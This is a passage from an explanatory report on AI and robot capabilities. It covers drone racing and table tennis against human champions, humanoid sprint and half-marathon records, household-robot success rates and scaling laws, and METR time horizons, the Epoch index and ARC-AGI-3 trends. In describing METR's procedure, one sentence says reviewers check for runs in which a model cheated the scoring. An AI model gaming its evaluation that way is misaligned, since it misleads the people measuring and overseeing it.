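| 2022, Zurich | Swift | Stereo camera and motion sensor | Drone won 15 of 25 |
| April 2025, Abu Dhabi | MonoRace | One camera and motion sensor | Drone won 3 of 3 |
| January 2026, Abu Dhabi | TII Racing | One camera and motion sensor | Human won 5 of 9 |

These are small samples. Two equally good racers would produce a score at least as good as Swift's about a fifth of the time, and a 5–4 result is little evidence that either side is better. The best autonomous drones are faster than champions over a clean run, but people are better at dealing with trouble. TII's Aaesha Al Shehhi told Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, that Kim could recover after a fall and the drone could not. The drone could also lose control in unfamiliar lighting or in air disturbed by another drone, though Kim had trouble with disturbed air too, and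 with nerves.

### Do sensors and hardware win these contests?

In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), John Billingsley, who helped start the robot table tennis contests in 1983, said Sony AI had used "sledgehammer techniques". He argued that Ace's cameras capture so much that a person with two eyes hardly stands a chance. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said in an interview for the article that a machine could easily win by firing the ball faster than anyone could return it, so the team had kept Ace's speed and reach close to those of a trained player.

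The measurements support Spranger's point about the arm, since Ace hits no harder than the professionals and with less spin. They also support Billingsley's point about the senses, since Ace reacts about ten times as fast as a person and measures spin, which people have to judge from the opponent's racket and the ball's flight. Dürr himself attributes much of Ace's advantage over earlier robots, including Google's, to custom sensors and a purpose-built arm.

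Superhuman senses were not enough, however. In April 2025 Ace had almost the same cameras as it did later and detected the ball only 1.5 milliseconds more slowly, but it lost to both professionals. Its later improvement must have come mainly from better training, simulation and a better arm. Sony AI could test the objection more directly by limiting Ace to two cameras at head height and adding 200 milliseconds of delay, so that it would have to read its opponent's movements, as people do.

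Drone racing comes closer to such a test because the league's rules removed most of the extra sensors. MonoRace had one camera, like the pilots, and still flew faster than they did. It kept some advantages, including very fast control of each motor and a motion sensor that measures forces a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the objection is much weaker here than in table tennis, and the results are good evidence that software can fly a known course at least as fast as a champion with similar vision.

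MonoRace relies on a map of the course and on the gates being rectangular, while Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt to other shapes without any training. It also can't detect other drones, and it crashed into one during a four-drone race at the same event. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a policy for the same type of drone that learns to fly directly from processed camera images, without separately calculating its position. The policy's developers think it is probably at champion level, based on the forces it can handle in flight.

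## Humanoid robots, fast at running and slow at housework

Sony AI's table tennis robot and the racing drones each have a body built for one sport. Humanoid robots have a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and their developers want them to do many kinds of physical work. Their skills are still very uneven. In 2026, humanoids beat the human world records for 100 metres and the half-marathon, but one of the leading household systems failed in 44% of its attempts to fold towels, make beds and tidy living rooms in unfamiliar homes.

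### Running records

In 2022 Cassie, a pair of robot legs developed at Oregon State University, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds. The best time at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2025, was 21.50 seconds. A year later, on the opening day of the second Games, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 9.39 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Four days later it lowered its time to 8.64 seconds.

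Beijing also holds a half-marathon for robots each April, alongside a race for people. In 2025, only six of the 21 robots that started finished, and the winner needed three battery changes and followed a human pacer (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). The winning time was 2:40:42. In 2026, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won in 50:26 without remote control (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but a person steered it and the scoring rules favoured autonomous robots. About 40% of the robots in the race were autonomous.

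The table combines the half-marathon times with records from both Games, which come from Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026).

| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best autonomous robot, 2026 | Human record | Robot's average speed, 2026 | Human's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 41.7 km/h | 37.6 km/h |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 37.7 km/h | 33.5 km/h |
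| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 38.1 km/h | 26.2 km/h |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 25.1 km/h | 22.1 km/h |

People slow down a lot between 100 and 1,500 metres, but the robots barely did, because electric motors don't tire as muscles do. The robots' lead is therefore largest at 1,500 metres, where the best robot's time was 31% shorter than the human record. In the half-marathon the lead was only 12%. Batteries and overheating probably limit robots more on a long run, but the half-marathon also took place four months before the Games, when the robots were less developed. Cold weather makes the battery problem worse. In November 2026 a small humanoid entered an ultramarathon in Antarctica, at about −24°C, and its battery died after 3 kilometres, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026).

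### What made the robots faster

Tiangong Ultra's developers made its torso and waist lighter and improved its motors, range of movement and control software, Rediff reports. The robot appears to have taken more than 50 steps in its 9.39-second run, compared with Bolt's 41 in Berlin, so its steps were shorter but much quicker. Short steps also make balancing easier. Honor's half-marathon robot had a liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 centimetres long, which Honor lengthened to 1.05 metres before the Games, according to Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*.

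It is unclear how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, emphasised different causes in two interviews. In People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), he stressed that joints stronger than the 300 newton-metre ones of 2025 had become common, as had lighter, stronger materials and batteries that release energy faster. But in *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (孙 and 华, 2026), he said the gains came essentially from combining large motion-control models with reinforcement learning. The running style emerged from millions of rounds of practice in simulation, and it reduces the load on the joints and the heat they give off.

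Cassie had also learned to run by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the record improved by only 13% in the three years after its run. The method alone therefore can't explain why the time fell by 60% the following year. Stronger motors probably explain part of the drop, since a policy trained in simulation can use only the power that the real joints deliver.

### Stopping, starting and passing a baton

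Cassie started its record run from a standstill and stopped without falling. Tiangong Ultra hit a padded barrier at the end of its 8.86-second run on 25 August and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told CNA that stopping safely, noticing unexpected obstacles and recovering from mistakes are harder to achieve than speed and matter more for useful work.

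The robot also started slowly. On the opening day it stood still for almost a second after the signal, whereas Bolt reacted in 0.146 seconds. Without that delay, its 9.39-second run would have taken about 8.5 seconds. The improvement to 8.64 seconds over the next four days could therefore have come entirely from a better start.

The 4×100-metre relay combined running with handling an object. Only one team completed the race and reached the final, which it won in 4 minutes and 11 seconds. Four 100-metre sprints at Tiangong Ultra's best speed would take 35 seconds. A team member told Global Times that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots following preset paths at high speed can easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

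### One more year at the same rate

The half-marathon time fell by a factor of 3.19 in a year, from 9,642 seconds to 3,026. Another year of the same proportional gain would give:

3,026 seconds / 3.19 ≈ 949 seconds, or about 16 minutes

That is an average of 80 km/h, nearly twice the speed of the fastest robot over 100 metres. At the same rate of improvement, the winner would average 255 km/h a year later and about 810 km/h by April 2029.

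The trend has to slow long before that. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed, so a robot would need about 33 times as much of it at 80 km/h as at 25 km/h. Its legs would also have less time to push. If the body moves forward one metre while a foot is on the ground, each foot has 0.14 seconds to support and propel the robot at 25 km/h, but only 0.045 seconds at 80 km/h. If the number of steps per second stayed the same, each foot would have to press down about three times as hard to hold up the same weight.

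Measuring from the 2025 race also exaggerates the rate of improvement, because the winner lost time to battery changes and most of the other robots broke down or dropped out. Developers can only remove these delays once. A more cautious estimate for the half-marathon is 33 minutes, a cut of a third instead of two thirds. A robot would finish in that time if better batteries and cooling let it run the whole distance at the speed already reached over 1,500 metres.

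Extrapolating from slow years can be just as misleading. Between 2022 and 2025 the 100-metre record improved by less than 5% a year, a trend that would have given 20.5 seconds in 2026. A trend based on two or three results can miss both a sudden jump and a coming slowdown.

### Why a towel is harder than a track

Running is physically demanding but predictable. Robotics lecturer Fung (2026) notes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that the track and finish line don't move, while a shirt in a laundry basket may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under another garment. Moving one part of the shirt changes the shape of the rest.

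Several features of housework make it difficult for robots:

- *Grasping.* A robot can describe the position of a rigid cup with six numbers, three for where it is and three for how it is turned, and calculate where to put its fingers. But the cup may be partly hidden or slippery, and a small error in the grip can make it tip or fall.
- *Soft materials.* No short list of numbers describes the shape of a crumpled shirt, and it folds differently each time the robot picks it up. Simulations also model cloth and friction less accurately than a running robot's rigid limbs, so practice in simulation helps less.
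- *Touch.* People feel an object slipping and tighten their grip almost automatically. Many robots rely mainly on cameras, which can't see the surfaces where fingers and object meet.
- *Long sequences.* Doing the laundry takes dozens of actions, and a mistake in one can spoil those that follow.

The need for a soft touch can be put into numbers. Many robot arms act like a spring that pulls the hand towards a target position:

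force = stiffness × distance from the target

A robot turning a microwave's timer knob may have its hand one millimetre out of place. At a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the hand then presses on the knob with 100 newtons, the weight of about 10 kilograms, and may break it. At 1,000 newtons per metre, it presses with one newton. The lower stiffness protects the knob but makes the hand's position less exact, so the robot has to adjust the stiffness to suit the action. *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives turning the knob as an example of a task that needs this control.

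The effect of long sequences is also easy to calculate. If every step succeeds with probability p and the robot can't recover from failures:

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 20-step chore 36% of the time. At 99% it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.5% it finishes 90% of the time. These figures assume that a single failed step ruins the chore, so a robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better.

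Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests and at board games than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. He reasoned that evolution had refined the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Running fits the paradox poorly, because it evolved long ago, yet robots now outrun people. Predictability may better explain which tasks are easy for robots. Developers can simulate a track or a game board accurately, and a program can practise on it millions of times, but nobody can simulate all the objects and rooms that a household robot might meet.

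### From camera images to motor commands

Traditional robots run a fixed program for a fixed task, with separate software for seeing, planning and moving. A vision-language-action model replaces these parts with one network. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the towel in the basket", and outputs joint movements. Examples include Physical Intelligence's π₀, Nvidia's GR00T and Google's Gemini Robotics.

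Developers usually start with a model that has learned to connect images with text, so it can identify a towel without ever having controlled a robot. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, often steered remotely by a person. Each recording pairs camera images with the movements that followed, and training adjusts the model until its movements closely match the recorded ones. When controlling a robot, the model produces a short burst of movement, takes in new images and repeats.

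Long chores are harder for robots that learn by imitation, because a small error can put the robot in a situation that none of the recordings covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Skills also don't transfer easily between robots. A humanoid reaching across a table has to shift its hips and legs to avoid falling, which a fixed arm doesn't need to do. Fung points out that some knowledge carries over, such as what a good fold looks like, and projects such as Open X-Embodiment use this by pooling recordings from many kinds of robot.

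Another approach leaves the planning to a general-purpose model. In HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a small humanoid by calling five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how the robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and builds a digital copy of it to remember where things are. The robot then threw away spoiled milk and fetched medicine from a drawer. It stood still between actions while the model worked out the next step, and the video of the drawer task plays at up to 14 times normal speed.

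HomeBody's developers had demonstrated only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. A separate test suggests that physical skill varies sharply with the task. Astra, controlling two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded in only 2 of 20 at a harder task.

### Success rates in simulation and in homes

RLBench is a simulated test in which a robot arm does 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, after training on 100 demonstrations of each. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The previous best was 86.8%, only 2.6 percentage points lower, so the benchmark may be close to saturation.

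BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do at home, is much harder. Most of the activities require the robot to move around and complete many steps. The best team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its tasks, and scored 26% with partial credit for the goals it met. No physical robots took part, although Stanford HAI's summary describes the 12% figure as a success rate on "real household tasks".

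In September 2026, the robotics company Figure tested humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes. The robots had to fold towels, make beds and tidy living rooms. They had practised these chores elsewhere, but Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and made no adjustments for them. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

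| Test | Date | Setting | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, 18 short tasks | 2022 | Simulation | about 48% |
| RLBench, 18 short tasks | January 2026 | Simulation | 89.4% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, long household activities | 2025 | Simulation | 12.4% |
| Figure, three chores | September 2026 | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The 12% and 56% results come from such different tests that the rise doesn't measure one year's progress. BEHAVIOR-1K covers a wide range of activities, while Figure chose three chores and trained its robots for them. But Figure's test was harder in one respect, since real towels and beds are less predictable than simulated ones. A better sign of progress is Figure's comparison with its own previous model, Helix 02, which needed training data from the place where it would work. In the 30 unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much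 task data, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

None of these success rates accounts for injuries or damage. ResponsibleRobotBench, a newer benchmark with 23 tasks involving electricity, fire, chemicals or people, counts a task as a success only if the robot completes it safely. The highest score Stanford HAI reports is 64%, by GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

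### Housework at the Robot Games

The 2026 Games included 21 events based on real jobs. In the household event, robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry. When a parcel's arrival was announced, they had to stop, bring it in and return to the chore. The chores were worth 300 points in total, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). If a person intervened, the judges treated the entire run as remote-controlled and halved its score.

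The Chinese company Galbot won with an autonomous robot that worked for more than 20 minutes and scored 305 points. *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026) describes this as close to full marks, so the final must have offered more than the 300 points for the basic chores. To rule out cheating, the organisers made teams repeat the skills after the event, with up to five attempts, and Galbot's robot passed on its first. The company also won the restaurant event, where its robot took 6 minutes and 55 seconds to pick up food with tongs, heat it in a microwave and serve a drink.

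These results are good evidence that a robot can do a long series of household tasks without help. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do in an ordinary home, because the teams knew the types of task in advance and could train for them. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that the robot's success rate may drop with unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

Most teams also chose remote control despite the penalty. One competitor told 雷峰网 that losing half the points was better than having the robot freeze or wreck the kitchen. The outdoor firefighting event had clear tasks, but rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. They had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, close valves and use a fire extinguisher. Only three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd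 WHRG* (2026). The Tiangong team, which shares its name with the robot that beat Bolt's record six days later, completed one of the three tasks.

The robots that are best at sprinting and at housework are different kinds of machine. X-Humanoid, which makes Tiangong Ultra, entered a wheeled robot in the job-based events. SeeLight S1, a household robot whose first 100 units began home trials in 2026, also has wheels. In a model apartment, it took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat chicken and serve a simple breakfast, according to *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026).

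### Scaling laws for robots

Figure's experiment also measured how much pretraining data helps. The company pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, a collection of recordings of human behaviour, before teaching it the three chores. A model with the same hardware and task data but without this pretraining succeeded in only 9% of trials. No test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so most of the gain must have come from recordings of other activities. 爱范儿 reports that performance improved predictably as the pretraining data grew, much as it does in language models.

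For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots to find out which training data matters. Performance in new surroundings followed a rough power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations with the same object or in the same place made little difference. For two tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new places. Speech recognition models also gained more from varied recordings than from extra audio of the same kind.

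The evidence on model size is less direct. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson combined results from more than 300 papers and found that performance improves as a power law with data, model size and computing power. The papers covered different robots and tasks, so the fitted curves are better evidence that performance improves with scale than of exactly how much it improves.

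Even if robots improve according to a power law, a dependable one may be a long way off. Figure's robots failed 44% of the time. If the failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of varied data, cutting it to 4.4% would take 100 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and 10,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.25. Better training methods could reduce the amount of data needed, as they did in chess and Stratego.

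### Data, hardware and reliability

Stanford HAI considers data the biggest constraint on robot models. Language models can learn from billions of pages already on the internet, but collecting robot data requires a working robot or a detailed simulation. The organisers of the 2026 Games released a dataset of 2,500 hours, less than half a percent of the 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI used for Whisper.

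Companies are quickly collecting more training data. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has about 100 remote-controlled humanoids that work up to 17 hours a day. At that rate they could record about 620,000 hours a year, although Lin and colleagues' results suggest that these hours will be much less useful if they come from the same few rooms. Figure's use of recordings of people may ease the shortage more, because people already do housework in millions of different homes.

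The Games provide an informal test of whether hardware is the main limit. Most teams chose to control their robots remotely, even though this halved their points. Remote control lets a person make the decisions but leaves the robot's arms, fingers and motors unchanged, so it would not help if hardware were the only obstacle. The teams' choice therefore suggests that the control software was the weaker part. The comparison is imperfect because the teams had different robots and some may simply have been cautious.

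Hardware still causes some failures. The finger motors of HomeBody's robot overheat during long use, and many robots still lack sensitive touch sensors. Hands are improving, though. At the Games, a robot with a 370-gram hand drove 18 screws in five minutes without human help, according to People's Daily. Stronger motors and better cooling contributed directly to the running records, but even a robot with an excellent hand can fail to fold an unfamiliar shirt.

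Reliability depends on both data and hardware, and robots are already reliable where the surroundings stay the same. Figure's earlier robot loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, or about 72 an hour, with extra safety barriers around it. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that success rates can approach 100% in controlled settings but fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He considers this lack of generalisation the industry's biggest bottleneck. In Figure's trials, the largest measured gain in unfamiliar homes came from more varied data on the same hardware, which supports his view.

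The remaining failures would be hard to live with. A robot that attempts ten chores a day and succeeds at 56% of them leaves four or five unfinished. Wang would consider it a breakthrough if a robot could do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place, which would still leave two unfinished each day. At 99%, the robot would fail once every ten days, but a single failure could still mean a broken dish or an injured child. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also lists pets, stairs and hot appliances among the hazards a household robot would have to handle safely. To make up for its robot's limits, the company 1X plans to let owners of NEO, its $20,000 household robot, book a remote expert to supervise tasks that are complicated or new to it.

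## General-purpose models and the length of task they can finish

General-purpose models struggle with long tasks, just as household robots struggle with long chores. Researchers measure progress by the task length at which a model fails half the time. For software tasks, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and newer estimates put the doubling time at three to four months. In spring 2026 the best model reached about 16 hours, and METR, the nonprofit that makes these measurements, was running out of tasks long enough to test it. Results inside AI companies are more modest. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

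### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon, measured in human working time, depends on the success rate required, which is usually 50%. It describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and says nothing about how long the model works. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

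1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
2. It connects the model to tools for writing and running code, then has it attempt each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
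3. It fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

The curve in the third step is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, it succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

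A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the project would often be faster.

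### Doubling times

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models (METR, 2026). The table shows the doubling time in days for trends that include different sets of models.

| Models in the trend | Old task set | New task set | Growth per year, new set |
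|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The top figure in the new column still relies on the old measurements for models from before 2023. The other two figures fell because the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The uncertainty is also large. For models since 2023, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days on the new tasks and from 129 to 211 on the old ones. The data clearly show fast exponential growth, but the exact rate depends on the choice of tasks and starting year.

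A tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

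The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon then rose from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months. It doubled every 113 days, in a range where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily.

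### Running out of long tasks

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
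| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus). The top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with about three times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wider interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail very few.

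Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The longest takes about 30 hours, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had already suggested in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

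In November, METR replaced its test with an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The limit METR reached in the spring was therefore a limit of its earlier test.

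### Many benchmarks in one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities. It combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, into a single score for each model. Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch AI can't simply average the results. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, by fitting a logistic formula:

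expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, the benchmark's difficulty is b, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The formula works like an Elo rating, with benchmarks as the models' opponents. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.2, the expected score is 12% for a model rated 130, 50% for one rated 140 and 88% for one rated 150.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model and a middling one took the same easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model took the same hard benchmark, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one. As models saturate older benchmarks, newer benchmarks are used to measure the top of the scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

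In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain in ECI corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By this rule, if ECI rises steadily, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### The acceleration of 2024

The index has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI first found that the index's growth rate increased by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

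In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This prevented curves with more parameters from scoring better just because they fitted past data more closely.

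Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

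Epoch AI estimates, from data to August 2026, that the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models. By the rule of thumb, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 130 days, similar to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. At 6 points a year, it would double every ten months.

The data show one change to a faster pace, with no clear sign of further acceleration or a slowdown afterwards:

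| Best model at the start and end | Period | Gain in ECI | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points between 9 June and mid-August. A pause of two months is not unusual, since more than three months separated the records set in December 2024 and March 2025. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6, about two points below the trend but within the range that Epoch AI expected.

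OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview made six months of progress in two months. That mostly reflects Anthropic catching up with its competitors, since outside estimates put the model close to the industry-wide trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's research.

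### ARC-AGI-3 in eight months

A single benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved much faster than these long trends suggest. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1%.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The adapted setup raised Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models in the standard setup. The benchmark is therefore saturated only in the adapted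 setup.

Models took longer to solve the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Scores near zero on either test did not show how soon models would solve it. Lacking a single skill can keep a model's score low, as Vaintrob pointed out for FrontierMath. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is good evidence that models gained abilities they had lacked in March, but poor evidence of how fast general capability is growing.

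### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that the yearly gains in hours were already shrinking when the paper came out.

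The single S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted it to minutes while METR fitted its trend to logarithms. Predicting 16 minutes for a model with a horizon of 5 is an error of 11 minutes, which is smaller than the 17-minute error of predicting 190 for a model with a horizon of 173. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is far larger because it is wrong by a factor of three rather than 10%. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and both were judged on the data used to fit them.

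Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a base model can do:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies capability by ten, and each arrives as the one before levels off. Capability rises from 1 to 10, then to 100, then to 1,000, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If no fourth technology arrives, growth stops at 1,000, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier data alone. Ge and colleagues argue that reasoning kept growth exponential after base models began to level off, and that progress will plateau without another breakthrough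 of similar size. They present this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

### Testing the S-curves on later models

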